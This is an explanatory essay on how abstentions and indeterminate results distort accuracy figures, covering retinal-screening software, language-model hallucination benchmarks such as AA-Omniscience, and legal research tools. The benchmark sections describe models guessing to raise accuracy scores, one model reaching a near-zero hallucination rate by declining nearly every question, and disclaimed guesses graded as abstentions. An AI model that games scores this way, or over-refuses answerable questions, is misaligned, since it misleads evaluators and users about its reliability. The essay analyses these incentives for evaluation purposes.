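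STARD, a widely used checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, requires authors to state how they handled test results that were neither positive nor negative, but it does not prescribe a method. EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results* also encourages them to report how many results were indeterminate and why, and warns that ignoring these results can bias the accuracy figures unless they occur at random. STARD-AI, an extension for AI systems, keeps the checklist's core principles, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026).

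Many studies have ignored the rule. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) pooled reviews covering 1,156 studies and found that only 35% had adequately reported inconclusive or missing results.

An invented example shows how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 200 have retinopathy, and the software rejects the photographs of 200 people:

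| Software's output | Retinopathy | No retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 126 | 66 |
| Not detected | 14 | 594 |
| Ungradable | 60 | 140 |
| All patients | 200 | 800 |

Researchers call this a *3×2 table* because it has three possible outputs and two true states. The usual 2×2 table omits the "ungradable" row, which gives a sensitivity of 126 out of 140 and a specificity of 594 out of 660, both 90%.

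A stricter method, *intention to diagnose*, includes everyone the clinic set out to test. Under the rule in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, an indeterminate result counts as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. In the example, sensitivity falls to 126 out of 200, or 63%, and specificity to 594 out of 800, or 74%.

The third method counts each ungradable result according to what the clinic does next. If the clinic refers those patients to a specialist, as it would after a positive result, sensitivity is 186 out of 200, or 93%, and specificity is again 74%. If it sends them home, the results count as negative, so sensitivity is 63% and specificity is 92%.

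The same calculations work for the 852 people in the IDx-DR trial who had a reference grade:

| How ungradable patients count | Invented clinic: sensitivity / specificity | IDx-DR trial: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90% / 90% | 87.4% / 89.5% |
| As errors (intention to diagnose) | 63% / 74% | 83.2% / 86.3% |
| As positive, because the clinic refers them | 93% / 74% | 88.0% / 86.3% |

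IDx-DR's sensitivity would fall by only a few points under intention to diagnose because the system declined so few people. That sensitivity would be below the trial's stated goal of 85% but, even allowing for chance, above the 75% that the trial formally had to rule out.

In a 2012 meta-analysis, Georg Schütz, Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey measured the effect of intention to diagnose in studies of CT scans of the heart's arteries, where calcium deposits can make a segment unreadable. Only 26 of the 120 eligible studies gave enough detail to build both a 2×2 and a 3×2 table. In those 26, moving from the 2×2 to the 3×2 table cut the pooled sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7%. The positive likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a positive result points to disease, fell from 9.1 to 4.4. Schütz also submitted the meta-analysis as a doctoral thesis, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit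 einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (2013).

Not everyone accepts the lower figures as the test's accuracy. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed the same 26 studies with a model that treats unreadable scans as missing data, and its estimates were close to those obtained by excluding those scans. The model estimates how well the test separates sick from healthy patients when the scan is readable, whereas intention to diagnose measures how often a patient who goes for the test gets a correct result. Someone choosing a screening system for a clinic needs both measures.

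Shinkins and colleagues argue that no single method is always best and that the analysis should follow the way doctors will use the test. They separate invalid results from valid inconclusive ones. A result is invalid if something, such as a contaminated urine sample, prevented an adequate test. If the cause is unrelated to the disease, researchers can leave the result out of the accuracy figures, provided they report how often this happened and why. They should rarely exclude a valid inconclusive result, which comes from an adequate test but falls between positive and negative.

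Their example is a study of CT scans for bladder cancer in 747 patients. The original researchers excluded five technical failures that were unrelated to the disease. Another 111 patients had valid but inconclusive scans. Excluding those too would have given a sensitivity of 94% and a perfect specificity. But these patients would have needed a further invasive examination anyway, so it was right to count them as positive. Doing so lowered specificity to 83% and the share of positive results that were correct from 99% to 58%.

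An ungradable retinal photograph is an invalid result under this scheme, but it is risky to assume that its cause is unrelated to the disease. Most programmes refer the patient, so counting the result as positive correctly describes the clinic's decision. *In a Large Healthcare System in the Bronx, Teleretinal Triaging* describes a programme that advised patients with indeterminate results to seek follow-up as if it had found severe disease, and a call centre tried up to three times to book them in.

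However, a patient who never attends the appointment is in the same position as one the clinic sent home. In the invented clinic, ungradable results work like positives if all those patients attend, and like negatives if none do. If everyone with a detected problem attends, specialists eventually see between 63% and 93% of the disease, depending on how many patients with ungradable images attend.

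### How many referred patients attend

Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, followed 390 people aged 60 or over in Punjab, India, after AI screening. The screening led to 159 referrals, some for disease and some for ungradable images. When researchers telephoned a month later, only 23 of the 159 (14.5%) had visited a health facility. Interviews suggested that the barriers included poor knowledge of the disease, transport problems, cost and attitudes to treatment. The screening took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably kept some people away from hospitals.

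At that attendance rate, a specialist would see only 27 of the 200 people with retinopathy in the invented clinic, even though the software and the referral rule together had a sensitivity of 93%. If half of the referred patients attended, the specialist would see 93 of them.

Attendance has been better elsewhere. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, pooled six studies and found that the odds of attending follow-up were 1.89 times as high after AI screening as after human grading. They think the most likely reason is that patients get the result on the spot.

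Some of the comparisons behind that figure are weak. In an American trial with young people, follow-up attendance was 64% among the 25 people in the AI group who had just received an abnormal result, against 22% among all 82 people in the control group, who had received only the usual referral for an eye examination. A randomized trial in Rwanda compared similar groups. Within a month, 51.5% of referred patients attended after an immediate AI-supported result and 39.6% after delayed human grading, a difference that is barely statistically significant.

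For abstention, the important figure is follow-up attendance among people whose only result was a failed photograph. They may be less worried than people told that the software found disease, and so less likely to go. The total from Chauhan and colleagues combines both groups, so it can't show whether their attendance differs. Some accuracy studies also leave out people who don't return. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) excluded patients who missed their follow-up screening. That is understandable, since nobody could check the software's answers for them, but it means the study can't show what happened to those patients.

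### Who is more often ungradable

Older people are much more likely to get no result. In the German hospital, the average age was 46 for patients IDx-DR could grade, 61 for those with unanalysable pictures and 64 for those without a full set. Pupils shrink and lenses cloud over with age, and both make the retina harder to photograph. The system could grade only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm, and it rejected about 60% of those whose cataracts obscured the view. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* found an average age of 72 among people with ungradable images in the national programme, which relies on photographs.

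The American trial shows a similar pattern. People aged 65 or over made up 48% of the 73 participants left out of the analysis but 31% of those who stayed in. Black participants made up 47% of those left out and 28% of those who stayed in. Abràmoff and colleagues reported no significant difference by race, but when Black participants are compared with everyone else, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand trials. However, the 73 include the 40 people without a reference grade, so the figures don't show that IDx-DR itself rejected more Black patients. To show whether it did, a report would need to break down the declined cases by group, as with the image classifiers that declined more cases from some groups.

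The evidence on whether ungradable patients are sicker is mixed. At the German hospital, staff failed to get a full set of pictures from 37% of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. That is worrying for a screening test, but severe disease in the right eye had no statistically significant effect.

Results from an American programme were less concerning. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, a study of American Indian and Alaska Native patients, reports on 799 people who had a full eye examination within a year of an ungradable result. Sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them than among other patients, although milder disease may have been. But these results cover only people who attended an examination, and those who did not might have been different.

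In Scotland, 3,567 people had ungradable images at their first screening. At the next one, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% had ungradable images again. Repeating the photograph is not enough for that last group. The Scottish programme examines such patients with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye, but until recently it did not routinely enter the findings in its central database. Some of the people counted as having no result may therefore have been examined successfully.

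### Whether refusing is safer than reading

Makers of these systems argue that a poor picture can hide disease, so refusing it is safer than giving a false all-clear. IDx-DR has a separate algorithm that checks focus, exposure, colour and field of view before the diagnostic part runs.

*The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers*, a Kenyan study, gives some support to this argument. The most senior grader judged 105 images ungradable. Another grader thought 46 were readable and found no retinopathy in 34 of those. Some of those 34 eyes may well have been healthy, but the senior grader did not think the images were clear enough to tell.

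Suppose the software in the invented clinic had to grade the 200 rejected photographs, and that it would detect 36 of the 60 cases of retinopathy, wrongly clear the other 24, and raise a false alarm for 28 of the 140 healthy people. If every referred patient attends, specialists see all 60 cases when the software refuses the photographs, but only 36 when it grades them. If half attend, the numbers are 30 and 18. Low attendance alone therefore does not make grading the poor photographs a better policy, because patients with a detected problem also have to make the journey.

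Reading the poor pictures can find more cases than refusing them if people are much less likely to attend a referral after a failed photograph than after a positive result. If half of those with detected disease attend but only a quarter of those with ungradable pictures do, reading finds 18 cases and refusing finds 15. Reading also spares 112 healthy people a referral, which leaves more appointments for others. But it gives 24 people with retinopathy a false all-clear, whereas a clinic that refuses a picture knows the patient still has no result and can call them again.

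Whether abstention shifts risk onto patients also depends on the care they had before. In the United States, fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended, so a patient whose photograph cannot be graded is often no worse off than before the screening. In the Thai clinics, a specialist had been reviewing the photographs remotely. Under the new system, some patients had to travel for a review instead, which shifted the risk and the cost onto them.

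Sending the rejected images to a specialist would avoid some of these journeys, but perhaps not many. In the German study, ophthalmologists could grade only about one in six of the cases that IDx-DR rejected for poor quality. Google's team considered letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases. This would be quicker, but the Kenyan disagreements suggest that less specialized readers may be too willing to clear a poor image.

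Taking a better picture at the first visit protects the patient without relying on a second appointment. The American trial did this by retaking pictures and using drops to widen the pupil. The German team avoided drops because widening the pupil can set off acute glaucoma, a dangerous rise in pressure inside the eye. But Hunfeld and colleagues cite a study in which this happened to only two of 6,760 people, and they now call for research into using drops when a patient has small pupils or a cloudy lens.

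## Language-model benchmarks and the model that rarely answers

Retinal-screening software rejects photographs too poor to read, but a language model can write a fluent answer to almost any question, whether or not its training included the facts. Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood a *hallucination*. How often a model abstains rather than guesses depends on its training and the prompt. Developers watch benchmark scores closely as they work on both, so the points a benchmark gives for abstaining can affect how models behave as well as how they rank.

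### One test, three rankings

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models from many developers, launched a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 short questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have to answer from memory, without web search, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

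The company reports three figures for each model:

- *Accuracy* is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions.
- *Net score* gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one, and gives 0 for an abstention or a partly correct reply. The total, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100, runs from −100 to 100.
- *Hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not correct, which means wrong answers, partly correct replies and abstentions together.

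The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines. It differs from both selective risk and the undetected-failure rate. Two models that each get one question out of 100 wrong can have very different hallucination rates. The rate is 100% if the model gets the other 99 right and 1% if it declines them.

People do confuse these denominators. The DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Those figures can't both be right under that definition, because they add up to more than 100%. The benchmark itself divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Those made up 46% of the questions,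 and 88% of 46% is about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the net score of 13 that the article also reports.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that a different model led on each measure when the benchmark launched. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 48% against Grok 4's 64%, which gave it the best net score, 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

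Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation of the net score, but they thought it mattered little in practice because no model declined more than 58% of the questions.

### The lowest hallucination rate

Six months later, a model came close to that strategy. In May 2026 the Chinese group OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-1B. It has one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. By September it had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. GPT-6 Astra had the best net score, 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%.

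A visitor to OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face asked whether the result was a mistake, and said that such a model would be almost ideal for retrieving facts. A reply, apparently from the developers, explained that a small model can get a low rate by often refusing to answer. They wrote that the figure has to be read together with the answer rate and accuracy, which is why they had not advertised it.

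Two published figures put quite narrow limits on the model's accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gives its net score as −1. Allowing for rounding, its hallucination rate of 1% means that it answered at most 1.5% of the questions wrongly. The net score means that its wrong answers outnumbered its right ones by at least half a percentage point, so it got at most about 1% of the questions right. Leaving aside any partly correct replies, it answered no more than two or three questions in a hundred, and most of those answers were wrong. A buyer who took the 1% for the error rate among its answers would have expected nearly all of them to be right.

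Other models of similar size tried to answer far more of the questions and scored between −70 and −89. Artificial Analysis called MiniCPM5-1B's abstention more honest, which seems fair, since a model that knows very few of the answers should decline nearly every question.

The net score is less helpful for choosing between models with different amounts of knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenBMB's larger model, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of the full set right. MiniCPM5-2B gave at least eight times as many right answers as the smaller model, yet had a lower net score, −12. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B got 16% of the full set right and scored −53. Among these three models, the net score fell as the number of right answers rose.

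In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, so later scores are not comparable with earlier ones. In December, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 led on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between the two is the 12% of questions it got wrong. Dividing that by the 21% it didn't get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Another very small model, LFM3-1.7B, came third with 8%.

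Carbon's low rate also came with a lot of abstention. The top three net scores all belonged to Fable 5.2 at different settings, and the lowest of them was 64, so Carbon's score can't have been higher than that. If Carbon got a share c of the questions right, it got 4% of the rest wrong, and

c − 0.04 × (1 − c) ≤ 0.64

which puts c at no more than about 65%. Carbon therefore declined, or only partly answered, at least a third of the questions, compared with 9% for Fable 5.2. It also gave far fewer wrong answers, somewhere between 1.4% and 4% of all questions.

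The last two columns of this table follow from the published figures if we ignore partly correct replies:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 79% | 57% | 67 | 12% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (December) | 65% or less | 4% | 64 or less | 1.4% to 4% | 2% or more |
| MiniCPM5-1B (September) | 1% or less | 1% | −1 | about 1% | over 50% |
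| MiniCPM5-2B (September) | 8% | 22% | −12 | 20% | about 70% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (September) | 16% | 82% | −53 | 69% | about 81% |

Carbon and MiniCPM5-1B have similar hallucination rates, but Carbon may be right on as many as 98% of the answers it gives, while MiniCPM5-1B is right on fewer than half. If the company published how many questions each model got right, partly right and wrong, and how many it declined, readers could calculate every column themselves.

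### When learning more lowers the score

The hallucination rate also feeds into the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight, of which 10% is for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. By that formula, a model that never answers earns all five of the points available for not hallucinating. Fable 5.2 earns about two. (With accuracy included, Fable 5.2 is ahead by ten points to five.)

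A model can even lose points under this formula by learning more correct answers. Suppose Fable 5.2 abstained on the 9% of questions it got neither right nor wrong, and a later version learned all of those answers but still made the same mistakes. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 88%. But every question it failed to get right would now be a wrong answer, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%, and its contribution to the index would fall from 10.0 points to 8.8. The net score would rise, as it should, from 67 to 76.

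What counts as an abstention is also debatable. Jackson and colleagues print the grading model's instructions in full, and one example is a question about who proposed a philosophical thought experiment. The reply consists of a disclaimer that the model does not know, followed by two possible names, one of them correct. Under the instructions, the right grade is "not attempted". A model that put the same kind of disclaimer in front of every guess could therefore have a hallucination rate of zero, although its users would still see all the guesses.

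### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks have the opposite fault. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep hallucinating partly because the usual tests reward them for it. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. Jackson and colleagues cite their argument as a reason for penalizing wrong answers in AA-Omniscience. The journal *Nature* later published a fuller version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

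They first trace hallucinations to the start of training, when a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Some facts in that text, such as a private person's birthday in an obituary, occur only once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data occur only once, then by an estimate of Alan Turing's, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next birthday fact to come up will be one the model has never seen. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so the model can't work out the date. But it has learned that sentences of this kind usually end in a date, so it supplies one.

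Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a model at this stage will hallucinate on at least about 20% of such facts. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match the training text in a fairly weak sense, as they tend to after ordinary training. The result holds even if the text contains no errors and includes plenty of examples of people admitting that they don't know. But models rarely make mistakes about facts that appear many times in the text, such as the capitals of countries.

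OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because later stages of training can teach a model to decline questions it can't answer.

The second half of the explanation concerns the tests that developers use to compare models. Plain accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. If the model's best guess has probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average, which is never less than the 0 points for abstaining.

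Guessing is always better than abstaining, however unsure the model is, as long as the model has a finite list of possible answers that includes the right one. The probabilities that each answer is right then add up to at least 1, so they can't all be zero, and the best guess must have some chance of earning the point.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks featured in four influential leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench grades replies on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations. A model could therefore still score higher by making something up than by admitting that it does not know.

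On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The later GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

### How large a penalty

The traditional remedy, familiar from school examinations, is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. A guess with probability q of being right then earns, on average,

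q − L × (1 − q)

This is above zero when q × (1 + L) is greater than L, so the model should answer only when q is greater than

t = L / (1 + L)

This is Chow's rule again, with the losses expressed as exam marks. With no penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold t is 0 and the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

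An examiner can get the same effect without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining and zero for a wrong answer. If abstaining earns 0.75, a guess is worthwhile only when it has more than a 75% chance of earning the full point. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores under the penalty rule, so both versions favor the same choices. Kalai and colleagues prefer to describe the rule as a credit because it is easier to understand.

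Penalizing wrong answers can change which model scores highest. GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini when the penalty exceeds about 0.08 points per wrong answer. MiniCPM5-2B overtakes Qwen3.5 9B at a penalty of about 0.16, so Qwen, which answers twice as many questions correctly, is the better choice only for someone who hardly minds wrong answers. Carbon could overtake Fable 5.2 only at a penalty of about 1.3 or more, and the penalty would have to be higher if Carbon's accuracy is below the maximum of 65%.

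AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might lower this to 0.5, which would put the threshold for answering at one in three. A model that answered everything and was right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0. A model that answered nothing would still score 0, and would still beat MiniCPM5-2B (−2) and Qwen3.5 9B (about −19).

### Stating the penalty in the question

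The AA-Omniscience prompt states that a wrong answer is worse than an abstention, but doesn't specify how much worse. That instruction alone doesn't determine whether a model that is 40% sure of an answer should give it. Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring rule in the question itself. The question might specify that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the question includes an instruction to make a best guess.

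The idea is that a model could then guess when a test calls for it without carrying the habit into other settings, much as students adjust their guessing to whether an exam deducts marks. Under an open rubric with instructions to guess, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and o4-mini answered 20.2%, which reverses their order.

Those results also show what happens when a model has to answer questions it would otherwise decline. The share of questions GPT-5-mini answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed as good as before, about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to give, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

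For the main experiment, the team gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The notes to the published code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, list GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-5.) They wanted to know whether each way of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple technique for reducing hallucinations:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
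2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, it gives the first answer. If not, it replies "I don't know".

Such a check can work because a model tends to repeat facts it has learned, while its invented answers often vary between attempts. Each cell of the table gives the score without the check, then the score with it. For both accuracy and net score, 1 is perfect.

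| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Net score, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, told that the penalty is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

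Without a stated rule, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave the check out. But it removed many more wrong answers than right ones. Gemini's right answers fell by 10 percentage points and its wrong answers by 19, while GPT-5's fell by 7 and 30. Gemini's coverage therefore fell from about 99% to 70%, and its selective risk from about 28% to 13%.

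With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty the team tried, including zero. Abstaining is pointless at zero, so the team used a different check there, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points at zero therefore comes from having a second attempt, not from abstaining. The experiment shows that a developer could use the abstaining version in a product and still do well on an accuracy test, provided that the test announces what it rewards.

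Telling the models the rule changed their scores even without the check. Grok 4's net score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question stated the penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right with no rule and 46% when told to guess. It trailed GPT-5 by 12 points in the first case and 4 in the second, so most of the apparent gap in knowledge was a difference in how often the models guessed.

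At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a model that never answered would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong, although the rule made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, more than a tenth were wrong. With one exception, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

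This small demonstration used one set of questions and ran each model at its default settings. The check needs three calls to the model where an ordinary answer needs one, and the scores don't account for the extra calls. The experiment can show which technique the scoring would favor, but because nobody trained a model on open rubrics, it can't show whether models trained that way would guess less in ordinary use.

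### What a score of zero means

A model can avoid a bad hallucination rate by never answering, and it can maximize its accuracy score by always answering. Penalizing wrong answers removes the incentive to always answer and much of the incentive to never answer. A model that never answers scores zero under any penalty, far below what a good model can score. Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67, and abstaining more would raise that only if the model withheld more wrong answers than right ones.

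Zero is still a useful line to draw on a chart. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, anyone asking the AA-Omniscience questions in November 2025 would have been no worse off, and usually better off, without 33 of the 36 models. This result depends heavily on the questions, because the team tested candidate questions on leading models and kept a set that was hard enough to challenge them. On everyday questions, many of the same models would presumably have scored well above zero, while a model that always abstains would still have scored zero.

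Models that behave very differently can also get the same net score. A model that gets half of the questions right and half wrong scores zero, and so does one that never answers. The first may be quite useful to somebody who can check its answers easily, as a programmer can by running the code, but the second is useful to nobody. A report that gives a net score should therefore give the coverage next to it.

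What happens after an abstention also matters. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit systems that pass difficult questions to a search tool. That could work for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered some questions correctly on its own. A system built on MiniCPM5-1B would send at least 97% of these questions to the search tool, so its results would be about as good as the tool's.

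Kalai and colleagues concede that open rubrics also have a weakness. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so the model has to infer the stakes from the context. A made-up weight limit for an elevator could do far more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. A test without a stated rule is closer to normal use, and it could in principle measure this kind of judgment by penalizing errors more heavily on more dangerous questions, although somebody would have to decide how dangerous each question is. The team would also like tests to deal with replies such as "I would guess", which don't fit neatly into right, wrong or abstained.

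Stating the penalty in the question can inflate a model's score. In their own figures, GPT-5 without the consistency check had a net score of 0.18 when the question stated the penalty and 0.05 when it did not. The lower score is probably the better guide to what people get when they ask without mentioning a penalty.

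## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that since late 2022, courts have sanctioned lawyers and people representing themselves who relied on chatbots and cited authorities that don't exist or don't support their point. Legal research companies have marketed their tools as safer than general chatbots.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate the American legal research market. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations connected to source documents". Thomson Reuters claimed to avoid hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, claimed that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts" because its controls required it to answer from reliable sources "or not to answer at all".

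All three claims rest on *retrieval-augmented generation*. The tool searches a legal database for documents that seem relevant to the question, then passes them to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. This helps if the search finds the right documents and the model reads them correctly. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested how often both happen.

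### How the researchers sorted the answers

They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick questions according to the results. There were four types:

- 80 general research questions, including some from practice bar exams
- 70 questions whose answers depend on the place or on recent changes in the law
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian was guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels
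- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

The team put each response into one of three categories. An *accurate* response was correct and cited sources that supported it. A *hallucinated* response contained a false statement, however minor, or cited a source that didn't support the claim. An *incomplete* response was a refusal, an irrelevant answer, or a correct answer without the necessary citations. A fourth person independently graded 48 of the responses and chose the same category as the team for 41 of them.

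These are the results for three legal tools and GPT-4, which answered without a database. The last column leaves out the incomplete responses:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated, all questions | Hallucinated, complete answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 34 of 165 (21%) |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 66 of 151 (44%) |
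| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 34 of 74 (46%) |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 87 of 185 (47%) |

### The tool that left most questions unanswered

Ask Practical Law AI ties for first place if we divide its hallucinations by all 202 questions, which gives the undetected-failure rate. If we divide by complete answers instead, which approximates its selective risk, it falls to last among the legal tools and does about as badly as GPT-4. On this second measure, its two-point gap with Westlaw could easily be chance, unlike its 25-point gap with Lexis+ AI.

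The tie with Lexis+ AI is misleading. Both tools hallucinated 34 times, but Lexis+ AI gave 91 more accurate answers, so it is better no matter how heavily we penalize errors.

The 46% is approximate because some of the 128 incomplete responses may have been correct answers without citations. If 30 were, the rate would fall to 33%. The results also depend on how false-premise questions were graded. A reply that the tool could not find any information on the topic counted as correct, but a reply that it could not provide information counted as a refusal. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to 20 of the 22 false-premise questions. Counting all 20 as correct would raise its accuracy from 20% to 30%.

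### Which product to test

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's tool. LawSites (2024) quoted Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at a law firm, urging the researchers to test "the ACTUAL LEGAL RESEARCH TOOL WESTLAW". Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI draws only on the company's own guides and checklists, not on cases and statutes, and that the company had designed the tool to decline questions unrelated to that content.

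The researchers replied in a statement to Artificial Lawyer (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024) that Thomson Reuters had denied them access to the Westlaw product several times. The company maintains that it provided access once it learned of the study, in the days before publication. Magesh and colleagues say they received access after the study's first release. They tested the Westlaw tool between May 23 and 27 and added the results on May 30. The tool's hallucination rate over all questions was almost twice that of Ask Practical Law AI.

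The breakdown by question type partly supports Thomson Reuters. On 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright law, Ask Practical Law AI gave 17 accurate answers and Westlaw gave 11. On 20 questions about how one Supreme Court case had treated another, Ask Practical Law AI gave no complete answers, and the company says this is how it should handle questions outside its material.

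But it didn't always decline the questions it couldn't handle. In a small sample of 19 questions on which federal appeals courts disagree, it gave complete answers to eight, and seven of those were hallucinated. Lexis+ AI answered 13 of the 19 accurately.

### Objections to the questions and the definition

Thomson Reuters also disputed the Westlaw result, telling Artificial Lawyer (*Thomson Reuters*, 2024) that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose hard questions and did not try to estimate the error rate in everyday use. They wanted to know whether retrieval had solved the hallucination problem, as the companies claimed, and only the companies know what customers ask.

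Hard questions probably don't explain the whole difference, because Westlaw also hallucinated on nine of the 20 questions about well-established rules. Strict grading may explain more of it, since one false detail made even a long answer count as hallucinated. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors were equally likely in every stretch of text, Lexis+ AI would have hallucinated in about 31% of its complete answers at Westlaw's length, instead of 21%. Length would then account for a little under half of the gap between the two tools. Even at 90% accuracy, one question in ten would not get an accurate answer, and the figure doesn't show how many of those the tool declined.

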